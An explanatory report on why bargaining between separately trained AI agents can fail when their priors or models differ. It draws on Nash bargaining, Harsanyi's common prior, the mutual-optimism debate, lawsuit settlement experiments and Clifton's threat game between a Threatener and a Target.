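# Prior and model disagreement as a cause of bargaining failure between AI agents

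## Bargaining, private information and the common prior

Bargaining between AI agents could fail because the agents have different priors or models. Two agents negotiating for different owners may both prefer a deal, and may even follow the same rule for dividing the gains, yet make incompatible demands. This can happen because each relies on its own estimate of how bad a breakdown would be, what the other agent prefers or whether a threat is real. This explanation draws on game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others do, and on political scientists' work on why states fight wars when a settlement would have left both better off. It is relevant to AI because companies and governments may train their agents separately and let them interact only afterwards.

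This report uses "bargaining" as DiGiovanni (2026) does in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, to mean any attempt to resolve a dispute over resources. The paper's examples for AI agents include legal settlements, the allocation of computing power among stakeholders, and the contents of the document that sets out how a jointly trained successor system should behave.

### One pot of 100 units

Suppose agents A and B must divide 100 units of a resource. If they agree on a split, each keeps its share. If they do not, they enter a conflict, such as a lawsuit or a war, in which each has an even chance of winning all 100 units and each loses 20 units whoever wins. Both care only about their expected number of units, so conflict is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 to each. This is the disagreement payoff, what a party gets if no agreement is reached. Any split that gives each agent more than 30 units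 is better for both than conflict, so A's share can lie anywhere between 30 and 70. These splits form the bargaining range. A bargaining problem is a situation like this one, where several agreements would leave everyone better off than no agreement but the parties rank those agreements differently.

The numbers come from Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), which uses them to show why war is a puzzle. The bargaining range is as wide as the two sides' combined costs of fighting, here 40 units, so whenever fighting is costly, both sides would have preferred some peaceful split to war. The argument assumes that there is some true probability that one side would win, that neither side is risk-seeking, and that the stakes can be divided finely enough.

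The range alone does not tell the agents where to settle. For that they need a solution concept, a rule that takes a model of a game and returns what the players should do or receive. The best known for bargaining is the one that John Nash published in 1950. Write *a* and *b* for the two disagreement payoffs and *x* for A's share. The Nash bargaining solution picks the *x* that makes the product (*x* − *a*)(100 − *x* − *b*) as large as possible. The two factors always add up to 100 − *a* − *b*, and two numbers with a fixed sum have their largest product when they are equal. So each side gets its disagreement payoff plus half of what remains:

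A's share = *a* + (100 − *a* − *b*) / 2

With *a* = *b* = 30, the result is an even split. If A's chance of winning were 60 per cent instead, the disagreement payoffs would be 40 and 20, and A would receive 60. The rule is mechanical once *a* and *b* are given, but both depend on a forecast of a conflict that has not happened.

### Types and the prior over them

Both agents in this example know everything about the game. Real bargainers seldom do, and for a long time game theorists had no good way to model this. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, traced the difficulty to an infinite regress. Suppose firms A and B compete on price without knowing each other's costs. A's best price depends on what A expects B's costs to be. It also depends on what A thinks B expects A's costs to be, on what A thinks B thinks A expects B's costs to be,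 and so on.

Harsanyi avoided the regress by defining a player's type as one possible combination of its private payoffs, resources and beliefs about the others. In his model, nature begins the game by drawing a type for every player from one joint probability distribution. Each player sees only its own type, but all of them know the distribution. Each player works out its beliefs about the others by conditioning that distribution on its own type. This turns ignorance about the rules of the game into ignorance about a draw with known odds, which ordinary game theory can handle.

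In a variant of the pot example, A's conflict payoff is still 30, but B is one of two types. Conflict costs the high-cost type 40 units, leaving it a conflict payoff of 10, and costs the low-cost type 5, leaving it 45. B knows its type, but A knows only that the two are equally likely. A makes a single offer in whole units, and B either accepts it or fights. Each type accepts any offer above its conflict payoff. An offer of 46 satisfies both types and leaves A with 54. An offer of 11 satisfies only the high-cost type, so A keeps 89 half the time and gets its conflict payoff of 30 the other half, an average of 59.5. A therefore offers 11, and the low-cost type fights.

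These rules form a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. Each player's strategy has one action rule per type, and each player does best by following its strategy, given the others' rules and its own beliefs about their types.

A prior is the set of probabilities an agent assigns before it takes a given body of evidence into account, and the even odds on B's type are A's prior. The common prior assumption is that all players start from the same prior, so their beliefs differ only because their information differs. In Harsanyi's construction, the players come to the game with subjective beliefs P₁(t₂ | t₁) and P₂(t₁ | t₂), where t₁ and t₂ are their types. Harsanyi uses the assumption to replace their game with the lottery, which requires a single distribution R for which P₁(t₂ | t₁) = R(t₂ | t₁) and P₂(t₁ | t₂) = R(t₁ | t₂). He calls beliefs that satisfy this condition consistent, but players' beliefs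 need not satisfy it. If A puts the chance of the high-cost type at one half while B is sure that A puts it at one quarter, no single lottery known to both can represent their beliefs. B would expect A to make the safe offer of 46, which is better for A when the high-cost type is unlikely, but A would offer 11.

Harsanyi acknowledged the gap and extended the theory to inconsistent beliefs in the third part of his work. His colleague Reinhard Selten had pointed out to him that a variant of the model with a separate player for every type does not need the consistency condition. More recently, *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors* (2025) gives a sufficient condition for an equilibrium in a wide class of games where priors differ. The condition is roughly that there is a single reference distribution under which the players' types are independent,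 and which gives positive probability to every event that any player thinks possible. The common prior is therefore an extra assumption, not part of the definition of equilibrium. Without it, though, each player's strategy must still be a best reply to the others' actual strategies, which are hard to work out for a player that does not know the priors behind them.

### Four causes of failure

Bargaining fails when the parties end in conflict, impasse or wasteful delay even though some agreement would have been better for all of them. It can fail for at least four reasons, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

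**Private information under a common prior.** In the example with two types, A's offer of 11 leads to conflict half the time. Each conflict wastes 25 units, because A's 30 and the low-cost type's 45 add up to only 75. Nobody has made a mistake: A's odds are correct, and B knows them. Nor would it help for B to announce that conflict would cost it little, since the high-cost type would announce the same in the hope of a better offer. This is the first of Fearon's two main explanations of war. He argues that lack of information cannot be the whole cause, because states can talk to each other, so an explanation must also show why talk fails. His answer is that each side has an incentive to misrepresent what it privately knows. (His second explanation, the commitment problem, concerns parties that can see a good deal but cannot trust each other to keep it.)

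Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved a general result of this kind for one seller, one buyer and one object, where each side's valuation is random, independent of the other's and unknown to the other. In general, without an outside subsidy, no trading procedure can give both sides reason to report honestly, leave neither expecting to lose by taking part, and transfer the object whenever the buyer values it more. The buyer gains by understating its valuation and the seller by overstating its own, and the rewards needed to keep both honest add up to more than the trade yields. Figueroa (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, restates the result's condition that it must be uncertain whether trade would produce any gain. In such settings, private information therefore makes some loss unavoidable even between agents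 with identical priors.

Bargaining can also fail because there are several equilibria. Suppose the agents in the original example have no private information and name their demands for the 100 units simultaneously. If the demands total at most 100, each agent gets what it asked for; otherwise they fight. Demands of 60 and 40 form an equilibrium, since neither agent gains by changing its demand alone. So do 50 and 50, or 35 and 65. If the agents play their parts of different equilibria, they can end up in conflict, although each has made the best reply to what it expected. In DiGiovanni's illustration, one agent locks in a demand for 50 per cent of the resource and the other a demand for 70 per cent. Agents can fail to coordinate even when their interests are not opposed. For example, two agents that are indifferent between two contract formats still get nothing if they choose different ones,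 though communicating beforehand usually solves this.

**Disagreement about what is fair.** Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, study games in which each equilibrium is supported by a reasonable principle. In their simplest case, two players get nothing unless they pick the same option. One option pays them 4 and 1, and the other pays 2 and 2. The first has the larger total, while the second is better for the worse-off player. The Nash bargaining solution recommends a fair coin flip between the two, with expected payoffs of 3 and 1.5. Stastny and colleagues express such principles as welfare functions, which score an outcome for the group, and use the term "normative disagreement" for cases where separately trained agents follow incompatible welfare functions.

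They tested the effect by training agents with two learning algorithms in several small games and comparing self-play, where an agent meets a partner it trained with, with cross-play, where it meets one trained independently. A pair received the full score if it reached the best outcome under any of the welfare functions in use, so the scoring did not favour one idea of fairness. In games with a single cooperative outcome, such as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation typically survived cross-play. In the bargaining games, it fell slightly between agents with the same welfare function and sharply between agents with different ones. The slight drop would be expected if agents that share a standard of fairness can still have some mismatch over equilibria. In one of the games, an agent mistook its partner's attempt at a fairer split for cheating and punished it.

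Agents that could switch between several welfare functions did much better, and failed to coordinate only when their sets of functions did not overlap. However, an agent willing to accept either of two welfare functions ended up with whichever one its partner insisted on. The experiments used simple learners in toy environments. The result also depends on an assumption, which Stastny and colleagues state openly, that both agents have the same correct model of the environment, including each other's rewards. They leave disagreements over beliefs and world-models to future work.

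**Disagreement about the game itself.** Suppose that A and B are bargaining over 100 units, and conflict would cost each of them 20. They have read the same records of past conflicts, conceal nothing, and have agreed to apply the Nash bargaining solution. But they were built by different developers, and each concludes from the records that it would win with probability 60 per cent. A therefore estimates the disagreement payoffs at 40 for itself and 20 for B, and demands 60. B reasons the same way and also demands 60. Their demands exceed the pot by 20 units, even though each agent expects an even split to be better for it than conflict. The perceived bargaining range, which uses each agent's own estimate of its disagreement payoff, still runs from 40 to 60. Greater confidence can eliminate this range. Fearon notes that if each side is certain of victory, each values conflict at 80 and no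 split of 100 can satisfy both.

This last cause is the subject here, and the example shows that it can operate alone. The agents have different private models, so the rule they agreed on gives two answers. A private model is the picture of the game (players, actions, payoffs, probabilities) that one agent uses and the other may not share. Neither agent has private information about its strength or what it wants. They have already agreed on one rule, so they don't need to choose among equilibria, and they don't disagree about fairness. In a pot like this one, a rule that equalises the two sides' gains over conflict would give the same split as Nash's anyway.

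Fearon would not count the example as a failure between fully rational parties. He follows Harsanyi in holding that rational agents with the same information should reach the same beliefs. He classes disagreement that arises from the complexity of the world as bounded rationality, though he calls it "entirely plausible". He adds that rational states should know that there is only one true probability of victory, and so that a mutually preferable deal must exist, but knowing this does not tell them which deal it is.

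Whether separately built AI agents would hold such conflicting estimates depends on how they are trained and deployed. Stastny and colleagues consider principals (the developers, companies or states that build or deploy agents to act for them) who train their systems offline and release them without coordinating. Jesse Clifton, a co-author, calls the resulting difficulty the prior selection problem. The agents need compatible priors about one another's private information, but nothing leads them to such priors by default. One agent may then make a threat that it expects to succeed, while its target thinks the threat is a bluff.

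## How different estimates of the payoffs block a deal

When agents A and B each put their own chance of winning the 100 units at 60 per cent, an even split would still have satisfied both, but no split could when each was certain of victory. Whether a deal is possible depends on how far the two estimates together exceed 100 per cent and on how much the agents would lose in a conflict.

### The condition for a deal

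Suppose two sides contest a prize worth *V*. Side 1 thinks it would win a conflict with probability *p*₁, side 2 thinks it would win with probability *p*₂, and the conflict would cost them *c*₁ and *c*₂. As before, each cares only about its expected gain. Side 1 values conflict at *p*₁*V* − *c*₁, so it accepts a share *x* only if *x* is at least that large. Side 2 values conflict at *p*₂*V* − *c*₂ and would receive *V* − *x*, so it accepts only if *x* is no more than *V* − *p*₂*V* + *c*₂. A split that satisfies both exists only if the least that side 1 will take does not exceed the most that side 2 will give up. Rearranged, the condition is:

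(*p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1)*V* ≤ *c*₁ + *c*₂

Because only one side can win, the two probabilities would add up to 1 if both sides used the same estimate. The left-hand side would then be zero, and any positive cost of conflict would leave room for a deal. Bargaining theorists call the excess over 1 optimism. It is a property of the two sides together, and neither needs to be especially confident. The sum is the same when one side puts its chances at 90 per cent and the other at 40 per cent as when both put them at 65 per cent.

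With 100 units at stake and a conflict cost of 20 to each side, the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning can add up to 1.4 before a deal becomes impossible. If conflict costs each side only 5, the limit is 1.1, and two sides that each expect to win 60 per cent of the time will fight. Raising the stakes has the same effect as lowering the cost of conflict. With 1,000 units at stake and a cost of 20 to each side, the limit is 1.04.

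Economists worked this out for lawsuits in the early 1970s. Yildiz (2010), in *Bargaining with Optimism*, credits William Landes and Richard Posner, among others, and John Gould published a similar model in 1973. In a lawsuit, both parties forecast the same event, a verdict against the defendant. Suppose the plaintiff thinks this has a 70 per cent chance of happening and the defendant thinks 40 per cent. The judgment would be $100,000, and a trial would cost each side $10,000. The plaintiff expects to net $60,000 at trial and won't settle for less. The defendant expects to lose $50,000, including costs, and won't pay more. If the plaintiff's estimate were 55 per cent, its minimum would be $45,000 and they could settle. In general, no settlement is possible when the gap between the two forecasts exceeds the combined costs divided by the judgment, which is 20 percentage points in this example.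 This is the same condition as above, because the defendant's estimate of its own chance of winning is one minus its estimate of the chance of a verdict against it.

Yildiz points out that this kind of breakdown does not depend on the rules of negotiation, such as who makes the offers and in what order, because neither party will sign an agreement it considers worse than going to court. He also notes that, given their beliefs, going to court is the best plan they could find. An observer with any single forecast of the verdict would still see waste, since settling for the forecast award would have saved both sides their costs.

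A court's decision rule can magnify or shrink a disagreement between the parties. Yildiz illustrates this with a result by Andreoni and Madoff (2007). As a simple example, suppose a judge will be either 40 or 60 per cent confident that the defendant is guilty. The plaintiff thinks the higher figure has an 80 per cent chance, and the defendant thinks it has a 30 per cent chance. If the judge awards the whole claim whenever that confidence exceeds 50 per cent, the parties' forecasts of the award differ by 50 per cent of the claim. If the judge instead awards a share of the claim equal to that confidence, the plaintiff expects 56 per cent of the claim and the defendant expects 46 per cent, so their forecasts differ by only 10 per cent. If their combined legal costs are 20 per cent of the claim, they settle under the proportional rule and go to court under the all-or-nothing rule.

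Making the loser pay both sides' costs makes settlement harder. Vasserman and Yildiz (2018), in *Pretrial Negotiations Under Optimism*, show that in their model this rule has the same effect as adding the costs to the sum in dispute. In the $100,000 lawsuit, the largest gap between forecasts that still allows a settlement would fall from 20 percentage points to about 17.

### Clashing demands when a deal is possible

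Two agents can meet the condition for a deal and still fight. If the cost of conflict rises to 25 units each, and each agent thinks it would win with probability 65 per cent, A estimates the disagreement payoffs as 40 for itself and 10 for B. B estimates them as 10 for A and 40 for itself. Both apply the Nash bargaining solution. With A's estimates, the solution gives A 40 + (100 − 40 − 10) / 2 = 65 units. With B's estimates, it gives B 65 as well, so together they demand 130 units out of 100.

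Yet an even split would give each agent 10 units more than it expects from conflict.

This clash is much easier to produce than a true absence of acceptable deals. If the two sides agree about the costs, side 1's Nash demand works out at *p*₁*V* + (*c*₂ − *c*₁)/2 and side 2's at *p*₂*V* + (*c*₁ − *c*₂)/2. Their total is (*p*₁ + *p*₂)*V*, from which the costs have dropped out. The demands therefore exceed the prize as soon as there is any optimism at all, whereas a deal becomes impossible only once the optimism outweighs the combined costs. With 100 units at stake and costs of 25 each, the numbers run as follows:

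| Each side's estimate of its own chance | What each expects from conflict | Shares for A that both would accept | Total of the two Nash demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 25 to 75 | 100 |
| 60% | 35 | 35 to 65 | 120 |
| 65% | 40 | 40 to 60 | 130 |
| 75% | 50 | 50 only | 150 |
| 85% | 60 | none | 170 |

Making conflict more harmful would widen the range of acceptable shares without changing the agents' demands. If the agents hold to those demands, bargaining still fails, and the failure does more harm.

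At 85 per cent, each side expects 60 of the 100 units from conflict, so the perceived bargaining range is empty. Neither agent can discover this from its own model without comparing it with the other's estimate. A calculates that conflict would leave B with −10 units, so B should gladly accept the 15 that A's demand leaves it. B makes the same calculation about A.

Both agents would reject an even split, since each expects 60 units and would get only 50. For them to accept a fixed split, their probabilities would have to fall to a total of no more than 1.5, or the losses from conflict would have to grow relative to the stakes. Otherwise, they need an agreement that includes more than a fixed split, such as a bet on the disputed estimate.

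The agents that demand 65 each could reach a deal without changing their minds about who would win. They fail because each applies the rule to its own model and acts as if the other had to accept the result. They could avoid this by agreeing in advance to split evenly whenever their demands conflict, by averaging their models, or by applying the Nash solution to each agent's own estimate of its own disagreement payoff. With estimates of 40 and 40, the third method gives each agent 50, but it rewards exaggeration. If B honestly reports 40 and A claims 55, A's share rises to 57.5.

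An agent could also fix the problem on its own by accepting any offer worth more than it expects to get from conflict. But a partner that knew this could offer it 41 units and keep 59. This gives an agent some reason to hold out for more than its minimum, even though two agents that both hold out will end in conflict.

### The dispute over mutual optimism

Political scientists have argued over whether rational opponents could keep different estimates until fighting begins. Geoffrey Blainey held that crises tend to end in war when two nations disagree about their relative power, an explanation now called mutual optimism. Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, object that an opponent's willingness to fight is itself evidence about its strength.

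They begin with a game in which Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, the higher number wins and each player pays a small fee. If either declines, nothing happens. A player who ignored the other's reasoning would play on a 4 or better. But Alice can work out that Bob would then have at least a 4, so with a 4 she can at best tie. She stops playing on a 4, and so does Bob. A player with a 5 would now face only 5s and 6s, so a 5 becomes a bad bet too. That leaves only 6s, and two players with 6s would tie and lose their fees. So Alice and Bob never play, whatever they roll.

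Fey and Ramsay prove the same for a broad class of conflicts. They consider all the situations in which war would break out. Because war is public, both sides know when they are in one of these situations. Averaged over all of them using the common prior, the two sides' chances of victory add up to 1, as do their shares under a settlement, but war also brings losses. At least one side must therefore expect to do better by settling. The result still holds if the sides are irrational in some ways, such as ignoring unwelcome news.

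It also needs an assumption about procedure. In Fey and Ramsay's model, war occurs only if both sides stand firm, and either side can get a negotiated settlement whose terms do not depend on who asked for it. They defend this as a way to isolate the effect of optimism, since a war that one side wanted to avoid but could not would have some other cause.

Slantchev and Tarar reply in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* that the procedure alone produces peace. In one of their examples, two states are equally likely to win, and war is worth 25 of 100 units to each. The available settlement gives one state 80 units and the other 20. The second state would rather fight, but the first can impose the settlement by choosing to negotiate. Both states know everything, so information has nothing to do with the resulting peace.

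In their own account, a state that does not know its opponent's chance of winning makes a final offer. Its choice is much like A's choice between offering 46 and 11 units in the earlier example, except that there the opponent's secret was its cost of fighting. The low offer is the better gamble if the state thinks a strong opponent is unlikely enough. War happens exactly when the state is optimistic in this sense and its opponent is in fact strong.

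Fey and Ramsay had already objected to this kind of model. They say that once its offer has been refused, the first state knows its opponent is strong and would gladly offer more, but the rules of the game prevent it. If the two states had a hotline, one would call the other to reopen talks. Slantchev and Tarar give two answers. First, if there are three possible levels of strength instead of two, a refusal rules out only the weakest, and the first state may still be hopeful enough to make another offer that a strong opponent would reject. Second, if the first state could always prevent war by reopening talks, it would never need to concede anything, because it could repeat an unacceptable offer forever while keeping what it already had.

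In a later paper, *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, Fey and Ramsay (2011) find that mutual optimism is not always necessary or always sufficient for war in models where either side can choose to fight. Slantchev and Tarar's tight link between mutual optimism and war holds for their model and their definition of optimism.

Both sides in this dispute assume a common prior. War in Slantchev and Tarar's model results from private information and a final offer, so the model does not show what happens when agents read the same evidence differently. Fey and Ramsay concede that their theorem may fail if countries start from different priors. To see why, suppose that Alice and Bob play the dice game without secret rolls, and each openly believes that he or she would win a contest 80 per cent of the time. Alice already knows what Bob believes and thinks he is wrong, so she learns nothing new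 from his willingness to play, and the chain of inferences never starts.

Fey and Ramsay also show that any such game is equivalent to one in which the players share a prior but process information imperfectly. They prefer this description because assuming different priors doesn't explain where the difference comes from.

Their settlement assumption is still useful for the two failures described above. If either agent could insist on an even split, the agents that demand 65 each would settle, because 50 units is more than the 40 they expect from conflict. The agents that each expect 60 from conflict would reject the split. A better procedure can therefore resolve incompatible demands without changing the agents' beliefs, but it cannot create a fixed split that both agents prefer to conflict when none exists.

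### Self-serving forecasts in a simulated lawsuit

The best evidence that people form such estimates from identical information comes from a series of experiments based on one legal case. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports a version in which a motorcyclist sues a driver for $100,000 after an accident. The researchers assigned 98 business students to be plaintiffs or defendants and gave both members of each pair the same 27 pages of testimony and background. The students knew that the other side had the same file and that a judge had already ruled on the case. Before negotiating, each student privately predicted the judge's award, with a reward for accuracy.

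The pairs then had 30 minutes to settle. They submitted sealed bids every five minutes, and each side lost $5,000 in legal fees for every round without a settlement. If they never settled, the judge's award of $30,560 took effect. The outcome counted towards the students' grades.

Before making their predictions, half the students also received a short text with a warning that disputants often overlook the weaknesses in their own case, and instructions to list the weaknesses in theirs.

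| | No list | Listed own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 26 | 23 |
| Average amount by which the plaintiff's prediction exceeded the defendant's | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average legal fees per pair | $27,308 | $13,478 |

Across both groups, the two sides' predictions differed by $6,562 on average in pairs that settled and by $41,800 in pairs that did not. The researchers had found earlier that just telling people about the bias changed neither their predictions nor how often they settled. People who learned of the bias expected it in their opponents but not in themselves.

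A pair that never settled paid $50,000 in fees between them, more than the $41,800 average gap in predictions among those pairs. So even the pairs that failed had, on average, some room for a deal at the start under the deal condition. That room shrank each round, because fees already paid were no longer a reason to settle. By the last round there were no further fees to avoid, so any remaining optimism was enough to rule out a deal. This comparison is rough, because it assumes the students cared only about expected money and because an average may hide pairs that never had room for a deal.

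Prediction gaps could accompany impasse without causing it. For example, stubborn people might both predict high awards and refuse to compromise. To address this, the same researchers and Colin Camerer had varied when participants learned their roles in an earlier experiment. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes the design. Some participants knew their role before they read the file. Others learned it only after they had read the file, predicted the award and judged what would be fair. Both groups had the same evidence and incentives once bargaining began.

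Participants who knew their roles from the start reached an impasse more often. Autor adds that once the analysis controlled for differences in perception, when participants learned their roles no longer seemed to matter. This is what we would expect if knowing the role leads to impasse by biasing how people read the file. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory, with largely similar results.

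These experiments do not separate beliefs from ideas of fairness. Participants gave both a forecast and their view of a fair settlement, and *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) presents the bias as one in judgments of fairness. Listing the weaknesses in one's case could change both the forecast and the judgment of fairness. The experiments therefore show that identical evidence can lead to incompatible positions and that these positions cause impasse, but they do not show how much of the effect comes from the forecast alone. Autor also lists the low stakes and the participants' inexperience as possible limitations.

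Experience does not seem to remove the bias. Vasserman and Yildiz cite a survey in which lawyers with more than ten years of practice gave themselves, on average, a 63 per cent chance of reaching their minimum goal in a case. They reached it 55 per cent of the time, and less experienced lawyers did about the same. In an experiment where an arbitrator had to choose one of two final offers, participants gave their own offer, on average, a 68 per cent chance of winning. Only one offer in each pair can win, so the average should have been 50 per cent. Vasserman and Yildiz argue that neither result fits a common prior, under which people with different information should still be right on average. Two opponents who both held the 68 per cent estimate could settle only if their combined costs were at least 36 per cent of the stake.

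But optimism does not explain every pattern of settlement. Yildiz notes that parties settle more often when the arbitrator must pick one party's final offer than when the arbitrator can choose any award, and that Henry Farber and Max Bazerman argued in 1989 that excessive optimism could not explain this.

### Language-model negotiators

There appears to be no comparable experiment on language models. A suitable one would vary what each agent believes about the other's valuation, or about what happens if talks break down, while holding everything else fixed. It would measure those beliefs and how often the agents fail to agree.

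Research on automated bargaining has so far focused on other sources of failure. *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* (Madmon and Tennenholtz) models principals' choice of which agents to deploy as a game, and bases one of its cases on data from bargaining between language-model agents. In a simpler invented example, two principals each choose between a cheap and an expensive model, and the second can also add a tool that looks up market prices. Each does best by choosing the cheap model, and the second also adds the tool. They get 3.90 each, but would have got 3.91 and 4.23 if both had used expensive models without the tool.

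In another of their examples, the principals must choose between free-form language and a structured format for their agents' messages. Matching choices give 5 to one principal and 3 to the other, while a mismatch gives each −2. If both randomise, as they do in one of the equilibria, their choices differ about half the time. Such a mismatch is a failure to coordinate on an equilibrium, even though both principals know all the payoffs.

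The framework records only the average payoff each principal gets from each pairing of agents. A low average could result from refused deals, poor deals or the cost of running the models, so it can't be used to tell whether the agents held different beliefs. The experiments by Stastny and colleagues isolate one cause of failure between learning agents, but it is a difference in standards of fairness, not in beliefs.

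Researchers could adapt the design of the lawsuit experiments to language-model agents. Two agents would receive the same case file, and each would forecast the judge's award before bargaining. In half the trials, they would learn which side they represented only after making the forecast. To separate the effect of beliefs about the award from that of views about fairness, the researchers could then give both agents the same instructions about what counts as a fair division and supply the forecasts, making them identical in some trials and far apart in others.

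## How mistaken beliefs about the other side lead to executed threats and refused offers

Two agents can agree on the payoffs of every outcome and still end up in conflict because one is wrong about what the other believes. *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* (Clifton, 2020) illustrates this with a game between a Threatener and a Target. The Threatener demands resources and threatens serious harm if the Target refuses. Following through would hurt both agents, so a Threatener that could reconsider would back down after a refusal. But some Threateners, which Clifton calls Commitment types, can bind themselves in advance to carry out the threat. The rest are Non-Commitment types. Only the Threatener knows which type it is.

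### When the Target gives in

Let *q* be the Target's credence (its subjective probability) that the Threatener is a Commitment type. Suppose the Target loses 10 units if it gives in, 100 if the threat is executed, and nothing if it refuses a bluffer. Refusing then has an expected loss of 100*q*, so the Target gives in if *q* is above 0.1. In general, the threshold is the loss from giving in divided by the loss from an executed threat, so a more harmful threat can succeed even if it is less believable. If the Target would lose 1,000 units from an executed threat, a credence just above 1 per cent would be enough.

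The Threatener cannot see *q* and has to rely on an estimate of it, *e*. A Commitment type makes the threat only if it expects the Target to give in, which here means only if *e* is above 0.1. It carries out the threat if the Target then refuses. So execution happens when

*q* < (cost of giving in) / (cost of an executed threat) < *e*

Take *q* = 0.05 and *e* = 0.3. The Threatener calculates that the Target would lose 30 units on average by refusing and 10 by giving in, so it makes the threat. The Target expects to lose only 5 units on average by refusing, so it refuses. The Threatener has bound itself, so it carries out the threat, and the Target loses 100 units. Suppose the Threatener gains 10 units from a successful threat and loses 20 by executing one. Both agents would have been better off if the Target had given in, or if the Threatener had never made the threat.

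### Which false belief does the damage

The table shows what a Commitment type does for four combinations of *q* and *e*.

| Target's credence *q* | Threatener's estimate *e* | Result | Target's payoff | Threatener's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.3 | Threat, refusal, execution | −100 | −20 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | No threat | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | Threat, Target gives in | −10 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | No threat | 0 | 0 |

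In the first two rows, the Target is equally sceptical that the Threatener can commit, and it is wrong both times. Its scepticism does no harm when the Threatener knows about it, so the damage comes from the Threatener's false belief about what the Target believes.

A false belief that both agents share does not lead to executed threats either. Suppose that 90 per cent of such Threateners can commit, but both agents believe the figure is 5 per cent. The Threatener correctly predicts a refusal and makes no threat. If both believe it is 30 per cent when it is actually 1 per cent, the Target gives in to many bluffers, but no one carries out a threat. Clifton concludes that agents who share a prior about the Threatener's type always avoid executed threats.

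Harsanyi would call *q* a first-order expectation and *e* a second-order expectation, because *e* is a belief about a belief. Different priors matter here because they can make *e* wrong. A Threatener that has never met this Target may estimate *q* by asking what it would believe in the Target's place, using its own prior. If its prior is 0.3 and the Target's is 0.05, its estimate will be wrong. Telling the Threatener the true value of *q* would correct the estimate, even if the Threatener still thought 0.3 was more reasonable. But when two agents are each certain they would win a conflict, learning of the other's certainty does not create a split that both would accept.

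Where the error falls matters more than its size. A gap between credences of 0.09 and 0.11 leads to an executed threat, while the much larger gap between 0.15 and 0.9 does not.

A Threatener must also be fairly confident in its mistaken estimate for a threat to seem worthwhile. Suppose it thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that *q* is 0.3 and a 40 per cent chance that *q* is 0.05. Its average estimate is 0.2, which is above the threshold. But a threat would bring it 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 units on average, so it does better by staying silent. With these payoffs, a Commitment type should make a threat only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the Target will give in. Treating an uncertain estimate as a known number therefore makes execution more likely. Asking the Target would not resolve the uncertainty because, as Clifton notes, a Target has an incentive to understate its credence.

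### What the threat itself reveals

So far, we have assumed that Commitment types are as likely as other types to make threats, so hearing a threat leaves *q* unchanged. If only Commitment types made threats, hearing one would raise *q* to 1 and the Target would always give in.

Suppose instead that Commitment types always threaten and bluffers do so with probability *b*. If the Target starts with a credence of 0.05 that it faces a Commitment type, Bayes' rule gives a credence of 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95*b*) after a threat. This is still 0.05 if every bluffer threatens, but it exceeds 0.1 if fewer than about 47 per cent of them do. Clifton's example therefore fits a setting where bluffing is free. Any chance of success then makes a bluff worthwhile, so every bluffer threatens and the Target learns nothing from the threat.

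Threats can be executed even under a common prior if bluffers lose something when a Target calls their bluff. Suppose they lose 40 units, perhaps through lost credibility. In one equilibrium, about 47 per cent of bluffers threaten, which brings the Target's credence to 0.1. This makes the Target indifferent, and it gives in 80 per cent of the time. A bluffer then breaks even, since 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 0, and a Commitment type gains 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. One in five threats by Commitment types ends in execution, although no one holds a false belief about anyone else's credence. This is an ordinary bargaining failure, caused by private information under a common prior. Clifton's claim that a common prior always prevents execution therefore depends on the simple version of the game, in which the Target learns nothing from the threat and the Threatener can predict the Target's response.

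The Target's beliefs about the Threatener's beliefs can make it more likely to refuse a real threat. If the Target assumes that the Threatener knows how sceptical it is, it will reason that a real Commitment type would have expected a refusal and made no threat. It will therefore take any threat as proof of a bluff, and its credence that the Threatener is a Commitment type will fall to zero. If a Commitment type then underestimates the Target's scepticism and makes a threat, the Target will be certain that it is bluffing and will refuse.

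With verifiable commitments, the Target would not have to guess whether a threat was a bluff. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* describes ways to make such commitments and gives an example from the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. One driver commits by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the car. If the Target could see whether the Threatener had bound itself, it would give in to every Commitment type and ignore every bluffer. The Threatener would never execute a threat, but the Target would lose 10 units to each Commitment type, including those that would otherwise have stayed silent because they expected a refusal.

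### Is this a problem about priors?

Rohin Shah, who summarised Clifton's post for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, objected in the comments that the language of priors adds little. In his view, an agent's best action depends strongly on who its partner is, so an agent that is wrong about its partner can do arbitrarily badly, and conflicting priors are one instance of this problem. He also thought the formal framing could encourage solutions that only work for ideally rational agents. The one benefit he saw in the framing was that it could correct people who expect Bayesian reasoning to make such problems disappear.

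The threat game supports his diagnosis, since nothing goes wrong when the Threatener knows its partner. Shah similarly wrote that even if only one of the two agents knows who it is dealing with, the results should be fairly good, and no threat is ever executed if everything is deterministic.

Clifton agreed that the agents' ignorance of each other was central, but answered that their principals could remedy it by coordinating on how the agents form beliefs. Shah replied that principals who could do this would deploy one agent instead of two. Another commenter thought that principals might be able to agree on a prior but not on how to handle every situation their agents could meet. Clifton's post had already proposed a similarly limited agreement, which would cover only high-stakes encounters and give the agents a rule for deriving a shared credence from data they have both seen.

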